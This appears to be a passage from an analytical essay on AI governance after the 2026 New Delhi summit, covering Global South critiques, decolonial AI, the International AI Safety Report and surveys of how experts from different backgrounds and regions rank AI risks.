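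Deshmukh and colleagues add the extraction of labor (including that of the data workers discussed earlier), minerals, land and water. They say little about how large these losses are relative to what countries gain from investment. Companies pledged more than $250 billion at the summit, most of it for infrastructure. Showing that a data center takes more from a town than it gives requires figures for that town's water, power, taxes and jobs.

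This threat model largely leaves out harm by a country's own government. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) cites an automated system in the Indian state of Telangana that excluded thousands of people from welfare. Segun and colleagues describe fears that governments in Uganda and Zimbabwe will use facial recognition against their opponents. The Ugandan police, whose cameras came from Huawei, say the technology helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. A government can invoke sovereignty to resist a foreign company, but also to dismiss criticism of how it treats its citizens.

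### Decolonial AI and what came after

Part of this thinking comes from decolonial theory, which holds that colonial patterns of power and knowledge outlasted the empires that created them. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac applied the theory to machine learning. Mohamed and Isaac worked in the industry they were criticizing, at DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent.

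Mohamed, Png and Isaac described three ways that AI can repeat colonial relationships. In algorithmic oppression, automated decisions favor one social group over another. Algorithmic exploitation includes relying on cheap data labeling and testing unfinished systems on people with weak legal protection. Their examples include the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica's election work in Nigeria and Kenya. In algorithmic dispossession, a few countries and companies write the rules and keep most of the gains. As remedies, they mainly called on researchers to question their own assumptions and learn from the people their systems affect.

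Later writers put more emphasis on ownership. Rachel Adams, who published *The New Empire of AI* in 2024, is one of Segun's coauthors, and their agenda treats dependence on foreign data and cloud companies as a safety problem. *AI Governance from the South*, by the Indian organization IT for Change, argues that governance should shift its focus from "downstream harms to upstream structural conditions", such as who controls the infrastructure. IT for Change would therefore probably not accept the language commitment as an adequate remedy, because the owner of a model that speaks perfect Tamil still controls it.

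The colonial comparison explains why the same countries often supply the raw materials and buy back the finished product, but it fits India awkwardly. According to Deshmukh and colleagues, India exports its own software platforms to other countries in the Global South. Its national payments system, meant partly as an alternative to big technology companies, now runs mostly through Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe. In Telangana, the state's own officials, not a colonial power, excluded people from welfare. A useful model of extraction has to account for power at several levels, including governments and companies within the Global South.

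### Whether a missed benefit is a risk

Suppose a clinic cures 60 of every 100 patients with an infection, and an AI system that works in the local language would raise this to 80. If nobody builds that system, 20 patients miss out on a cure. If the clinic installs a system that mistranslates prescriptions, and cures fall to 50, the system harms 10 patients. Most definitions of risk include only the harm to those 10.

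The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the probability and severity of a harm. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines it as the probability of an outcome worse than the status quo. Both definitions leave out benefits that fail to arrive, and there are good reasons for this. If missed benefits counted as risks, the list of risks would be endless, and a company could describe any delay to its product as a danger and any sale as a safety measure. Deshmukh and colleagues note that technology companies already use the "digital divide" to argue for more investment in the Global South.

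The case for counting missed benefits is that a patient who dies for lack of a working system loses as much as one who dies from a bad translation. The AI safety community also accepts a version of this argument. Carlsmith uses a definition of existential catastrophe based on humanity's lost potential, which could cover a future in which people permanently stop making progress, even if nobody is worse off than today. Someone who counts that as a catastrophe can't reject the concerns raised at the New Delhi summit just because they involve lost benefits.

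Exclusion can also leave people worse off than before, which is a harm under either definition. If companies in rich countries automate their customer service, call center workers in Manila lose their jobs. A street trader whose local bank used to lend on the manager's judgment may lose access to credit when a scoring system finds no formal records.

For the remaining cases, it makes sense to count missed benefits when deciding what to do but to keep them separate from harms in a threat model, because the remedies can conflict. Releasing the system sooner for the 20 patients would leave less time for the testing that the 10 need. The New Delhi Declaration strongly favors speed, and its promise of "wide-scale adoption" doesn't help a clinic decide when a system is ready.

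### What the scientific report covers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is almost the opposite of the declaration. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, presented it in New Delhi. The governments at Bletchley Park commissioned the report series to build a shared scientific understanding of advanced AI. A panel with nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union advised on the 2026 report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The nominating countries included Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, but not the United States.

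Only the countries invited to the British safety summit at Bletchley Park were entitled to nominate panel members, so that guest list still affects who advises on the science. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers, nearly all from European or North American institutions, have full control over the content.

In a 52-page chapter, Bengio and colleagues devote 26 pages to malicious use, 13 to malfunctions and 12 to systemic risks. The section on systemic risks covers only jobs and human autonomy. They give inequality within and between countries a single paragraph, citing an estimate that AI could raise growth in advanced economies more than twice as much as in low-income ones. They also warn that companies may automate services they now buy from abroad, which could close off a traditional route to development.

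Bengio and colleagues report that more than half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use AI, compared with less than 10 percent in many lower-income economies. The estimates come largely from Microsoft Windows users, with adjustments for countries where fewer people own computers. They don't measure how much people benefit from using AI.

The first edition, in January 2025, was broader, with sections on the global divide in AI research, market concentration, bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities because uncertainty is greatest there, and to complement a new UN scientific panel that covers wider social effects. This division of labor is sensible if governments give the report and the panel equal attention. But the report still has "AI safety" in its title, and a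 minister who reads only this report would learn much more about bioweapons than about dependence on foreign suppliers.

Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, apparently saw no conflict between the report and the summit. In a foreword to the report, he praises its work on dangerous-capability thresholds and writes that for the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and capable institutions. He also asks for fair access to computing power and data. The declaration adopted his request for access but does not mention thresholds.

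### Critics of the summit

Some of the strongest criticism of the New Delhi summit came from people who share its stated concerns. A month before it, Deshmukh and colleagues, who work with the AI Now Institute in New York and the Aapti Institute in India, warned that "democratizing" AI could mean just giving everyone a chatbot. They describe governments in the Global South advertising their populations to AI companies as customers and sources of data, partly out of fear of being left behind. On this account, that fear makes countries dependent. A government that feels it must adopt AI immediately is poorly placed to negotiate over price, data or the right to inspect a system.

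Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* welcomes the wider participation but finds the commitments "operationally thin". The South African research institute points out that Seoul produced plans for more AI safety institutes and Paris a coalition on AI's environmental effects, while New Delhi produced no new coalition among middle powers. The institute wants researchers to track the pledged investment and whether it serves the public.

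*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) argues that the summit was less open than its attendance suggested. The summit recorded 600,000 participants, against just over 1,000 in Paris, but civil society groups had no place in the main discussions on the day the technology executives appeared. It also coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Speakers raised some of these problems on a panel held in a distant room, in the last session of the last day.

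These critics mostly want governments to restrain AI companies more, while the Indian government wants to attract their investment. Both can claim to speak for the Global South, though Deshmukh and colleagues object to treating it as a single political actor. Orembo reports that at the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, a delegate from Pakistan complained that a small group of countries and companies writes safety standards, and one from South Africa demanded frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Neither Pakistan nor South Africa signed the New Delhi Declaration. Costa Rica's science minister, whose government did sign, warned that if a few countries hold the infrastructure, they will also hold the evidence about its risks.

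### African research on catastrophic risk

Other researchers in the Global South think their governments worry too little about catastrophe. The ILINA Program in Nairobi studies catastrophic and existential risks, and its 2025 topics for junior fellows included how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risk (ILINA). This assumes that they should be more concerned, which a fellow might reasonably want to investigate first. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome* (2023) argues that one of these countries might play a part in the development of a powerful misaligned AI, for instance if developers needed to train models in its physical environment. That would give the country some influence over safety, though the argument depends on how developers choose to train such models.

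Ireri and colleagues, several of whom work at ILINA, examine how severe risks would differ in Africa. They set the threshold for a severe risk at grave injury or death for thousands of people, or economic damage equal to 5 percent of a country's GDP. In a country with a GDP of $10 billion, that is $500 million. California's and New York's frontier AI laws use $1 billion, and the Anthropic and OpenAI policies they cite refer to hundreds of billions, so none of these would cover an economic disaster of that size. In the United States, where GDP is roughly $30 trillion, 5 percent is $1.5 trillion. The threshold for deaths stays at thousands whether a country has 200 million people or 200,000.

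They treat risk as a combination of a hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability. For example, an AI-assisted attack on a mobile payment service might be a nuisance in a country where most people also have bank cards. In a country where nearly all traders depend on the service and keep little cash, the same attack could stop food deliveries within days. The hacker and the AI model are the same in both countries, so testing the model alone can't show this difference in harm.

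Ireri and colleagues conclude that Africa is unlikely to have distinct pathways to misalignment, and that unfamiliar conditions there are more likely to expose faults a system would have anywhere. This makes sense because, in the misalignment threat model, the problem comes from how developers train a system, which happens before it reaches most countries. The researchers' location changed their thresholds and their account of who is vulnerable, but not their view of how misalignment arises. They also belong to an international research network and thank Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, for comments.

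Ireri and colleagues hold that a severe risk has to develop fast enough to overwhelm a society's normal ability to cope, whereas Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa, is more concerned with "slow violence", such as a welfare system that wrongly rejects people for years and offers no appeal. Orembo accepts that deceptive models and biological weapons deserve attention, but argues that safety proposals often assume working courts, reliable electricity and a regulator with real power. For example, a company's transparency report achieves little in a country where nobody can act on it.

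These positions don't divide people into separate camps. Chinasa Okolo, who criticized the summit for sidelining civil society, is also one of Ireri's coauthors. Orembo and Segun and colleagues both want an African safety institute, which could test a medical translator as well as a model's ability to help with weapons. In 2025, Segun and colleagues found concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8 percent of the African countries measured, and no dedicated institute on the continent, though Kenya takes part in the international network of safety institutes. Orembo thinks a regional institute under the African Union is more realistic than 54 national ones, but it would need access to the most advanced models before release. Existing institutes get this access through voluntary agreements with AI companies, which may see little reason to make similar agreements with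 an institute whose member countries bring them few customers.

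## Do background and region predict which risks experts rate highest?

The Nairobi researchers who study severe risks in Africa changed the usual thresholds but kept the usual account of misalignment. This suggests that region affects some judgments and not others, though one group can't settle the question. Published threat models are also weak evidence of their authors' judgment, because employers and stated limits of scope affect them too. Counts of published papers show what researchers study, which may not be what worries them most. A better test would ask many experts the same questions and compare the answers by region, employer and training. A few recent surveys come close to this.

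### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts fill in a questionnaire separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group, and seeing the reasons helps people notice when they have misunderstood a question. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three.

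For each of the study's 24 risks, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm it might cause within five years. An expert who put 15 points on minor harm, 40 on substantial, 25 on severe and 20 on catastrophic would give the risk an average severity of 3.5 out of 5 and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Experts did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organizations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

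| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The averages are so close that their order means little. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems.

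Two more risks stayed above 10 percent even with mitigation: environmental harm at 12 percent, and inequality and unemployment at 11 percent. Misalignment, which the study rated separately, fell to 9 percent. Company safety frameworks mostly leave out unemployment and the concentration of power, but the experts consider both very serious. Most of these experts come from the same parts of the world as the companies, so the omission probably doesn't reflect a consensus among Western experts that these risks are minor.

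"Catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the loss would reach $100 billion, even if society was doing well overall. An expert thinking of lost wages and another thinking of a pandemic could therefore both answer 12 percent while rating very different harms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent across types of harm.

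Experts also rated severity only for risks in their own fields. Thirty-four people listed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 120 for dangerous capabilities. Someone who has spent years studying AI's environmental harms probably thought they were important to begin with. So when two risks get different scores, the difference may be partly due to who rated them.

On one question, every expert chose the three risks from the full list that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of experts, followed by power centralization (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). These risks were chosen only about twice as often as they would have been if the picks had been spread evenly (12.5 percent). Overreliance on AI came eighth on this question but 20th for severity.

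### What the panel can show about region

Of the 211 experts who gave a region, 43 percent were from North America and 36 percent from Europe. Three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Of the 227 who gave an employer, nine worked at frontier AI companies and 102 at universities. Nearly all had worked on AI risk for at least two years, so the panel probably included few people who think the whole subject is overblown.

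Saeri and colleagues report no results by region, employer or discipline in the paper or its supplement, so the study doesn't show whether background predicts ratings. If the public, anonymized data include the answers about background, someone else could check. The question about top concerns would be the best one to use, because everyone chose from the same list. For the severity ratings, first-round answers would be better than final ones, because reading one another's reasons may have made the experts' ratings more similar.

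The panel is too small to reveal subtle differences between groups. For a risk that about a quarter of experts picked, North Americans and Europeans would have to differ by roughly 19 percentage points or more for the gap to be reliably detected. Frontier company staff and university staff would have to differ by more than 40 points. The panel includes only two people from Africa, too few to represent the continent.

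One expert's written comment shows how experience can affect a rating. The expert rated cloud providers as highly responsible for inequality and unemployment, and explained that their own startup had struggled to get chips because the providers favored large existing clients. An expert working for one of those clients might never have noticed the problem.

In a May 2024 poll for the United Nations, 348 experts in 68 countries rated how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. Of these experts, 78 percent were concerned about damage to the reliability of information, 74 percent about inequality from control over AI, and 67 percent about discrimination. Fewer than half were concerned about AI systems taking unintended actions on their own, a category that included loss of human control.

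The UN's report says views varied by region and gender, and cites this as a reason to include a wide range of people when defining shared risks. But the UN asked about the next 18 months, so a person who expects AI to escape control in ten years could truthfully have said they weren't concerned. The contrast with the Delphi results therefore doesn't show that a more international panel worries less about loss of control.

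### What 4,260 AI researchers worry about

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) had a sample large enough to find small differences. In summer 2024, the researchers emailed about 99,500 people who had recently published AI papers. They analyzed 4,260 responses from people working in 92 countries, 81 percent of whom were men. Drawing on feminist sociology, they predicted that marginalized groups would prioritize different issues because of their "standpoints", the idea being that a person's position in society affects what they notice. For example, people whom a system treats badly may see faults that its designers miss.

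Besides multiple-choice questions about risks and benefits, the survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories and looked for differences by gender, type of employer and several attitudes, including whether someone thinks AGI is inevitable.

| Main worry | Groups compared | Share naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Women / men | 8% / 4% |
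| Hype | Company researchers / others | 7% / 4% |
| Jobs | Company researchers / others | 9% / 7% |
| Environment | Company / university researchers | 0% / 2% |
| Existential risk or alignment | Think AGI is inevitable / don't | 5% / 1% |
| Privacy | Think AGI is inevitable / don't | 5% / 2% |
| Hype | Think AGI is inevitable / don't | 2% / 10% |

As the prediction about marginalized groups suggests, women were more likely than men to name bias, but the effect is modest, since more than nine in ten women named something else. Women were also more likely to think regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, though almost all the men agreed. An earlier survey of alignment researchers also found differences between men and women, but it included at most 20 women. O'Donovan and colleagues report no comparisons by race, so their survey tests only part of the standpoint idea.

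Some of the largest gaps in the table are between experts with different beliefs about AGI. But such a belief is an opinion rather than a background, and it may itself depend on a person's training or employer. Dividing the sample in five ways across 51 categories also gives about 250 possible comparisons, of which about a dozen would look significant by chance. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gaps on privacy and the environment, or the gap between company researchers and others on hype. The two-point gap on jobs is less certain and, if real, a little surprising, because company researchers might be expected to play down the damage their products could do to employment.

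O'Donovan and colleagues expected AI researchers' views to differ markedly from the public's. They did differ on benefits: 36 percent of the British public surveyed didn't believe AI would have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1 percent of the researchers. But both groups chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Working in AI seems to make people more hopeful about the technology without much changing their main worries, although the public sample was British and the researchers came from around the world.

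The paper emphasizes that only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. This figure partly depends on how the answers were sorted. There were separate categories for alignment and control (4 percent), advanced AI (2 percent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 percent) and disempowerment (1 percent). Including them could raise the share to as much as 12 percent. Researchers were also asked for just one worry, so someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of human extinction might still name misinformation because it is happening now.

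O'Donovan and colleagues don't report how the worries of people working in low- and middle-income countries compared with everyone else's. Their survey included 714 such people, 60 percent of them in China or India, which is enough to reliably detect a gap of about three percentage points on a worry that 5 percent of people name. They did compare researchers in Britain with the rest and found no substantial differences on any major issue. Even a full regional comparison would miss some of the people most likely to disagree, because the survey was in English and went only to people who had published papers in English.

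### Influence, selection and exposure

The gap between women and men on bias could have arisen in at least three ways. Women may have met biased systems or biased colleagues, and this may have changed what they consider important. Women who already care about fairness may also be more likely to choose research on AI's social effects, where they keep thinking about bias. Or women may have heard more arguments about bias than men have, in which case men who heard the same arguments would worry as much. O'Donovan and colleagues compared two groups at a time without adjusting for research field, so their results fit all three explanations.

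Which explanation is right matters to anyone choosing a panel. If exposure is the main cause, a panel of similar people could learn about the risks it overlooks by reading more widely. If influence is the main cause, the panel needs members with different experiences. If selection is the main cause, the panel's conclusions may depend heavily on which fields the organizers invite. Agreement within one field would then be weak evidence that its members learned something others missed.

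Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that exposure to AI safety concepts helps explain the disagreement. Of the experts surveyed, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

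The data show a weak link between unfamiliarity and lower concern, not the strong link described in the conclusion. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. A few safety researchers could produce much of a correlation this weak. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. All nine averages published for the safety researchers are consistent with a group of exactly seven people (1.57 is eleven sevenths, for instance). Most of them came from the fellowship that funded the survey, and people usually apply for an AI safety fellowship because they are already worried.

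Experts can also hold an idea without knowing the term for it. About half the experts agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence, although most of them didn't know that term.

Field also ran a small experiment, which is better suited to testing the effect of exposure. Participants read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three warned about AI or other dangerous technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field found no clear effect. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. A short text may also change people's views much less than years of conversation with colleagues.

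### An audience at Harvard

A longer argument seems to have moved people more. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers 89 people gave before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 to about 70 percent.

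The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most, raising them by 12 percentage points on average, and none lowered theirs. Those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3 points on average. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

This is some evidence for exposure, but the study had no control group and measured opinions right after the event, when people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Nobody knows whether the change lasted.

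The answers from before the talk are better evidence for selection. Newcomers began with roughly the same estimates as people who knew the arguments well, so many of them evidently found the danger plausible before they had heard much about it, which may be why they came to a talk with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93 percent of the matched participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only about 40 percent agreed in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates that Kestin and Soares cite, though opinion may have changed in between.

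### A design that could tell them apart

To separate the three explanations, researchers would have to ask people about risks before they choose a field and again after they have worked in it. Entry to the field would also have to be partly random, because otherwise the people who enter will differ from those who don't.

AI safety training programs could provide this, because they turn away many qualified applicants. Researchers could ask a large group of computer science students to choose their top three concerns from the Delphi study's list. When some of these students applied to a program, the program could accept the strongest applicants as usual and hold a lottery among those near the cutoff. A random half of those who lost the lottery would receive the program's reading list.

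Suppose that, before applying, 40 percent of the students in the lottery chose misalignment as a top concern, compared with 15 percent of their classmates. The program couldn't have caused that 25-point gap, so it would measure selection. Two years later, the share might be 45 percent among losers who received nothing, 50 percent among those who received the readings, and 60 percent among the winners. The rise from 40 to 45 would reflect events in the wider world. The readings would account for another 5 points, and working in the program would add 10 more. A similar lottery for a fellowship in AI ethics or labor economics would show whether other fields also change people's judgment or mostly attract people who already hold the views common in those fields.

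Experts from different regions may also rate risks differently because the risks themselves differ, rather than because their judgment does. A Kenyan expert may rate dependence on foreign suppliers higher than an American does because Kenya depends on them more. To check this, researchers could ask both experts to rate the risk for the same tax office twice, once in a small country that rents its AI agents from abroad and once in the United States. If the two experts agreed about each version, any difference in their general ratings would probably come from having different countries in mind. If they disagreed about the same version, their backgrounds would be a more likely explanation, though researchers would still have to rule out selection because they can't randomly assign where people grow up.
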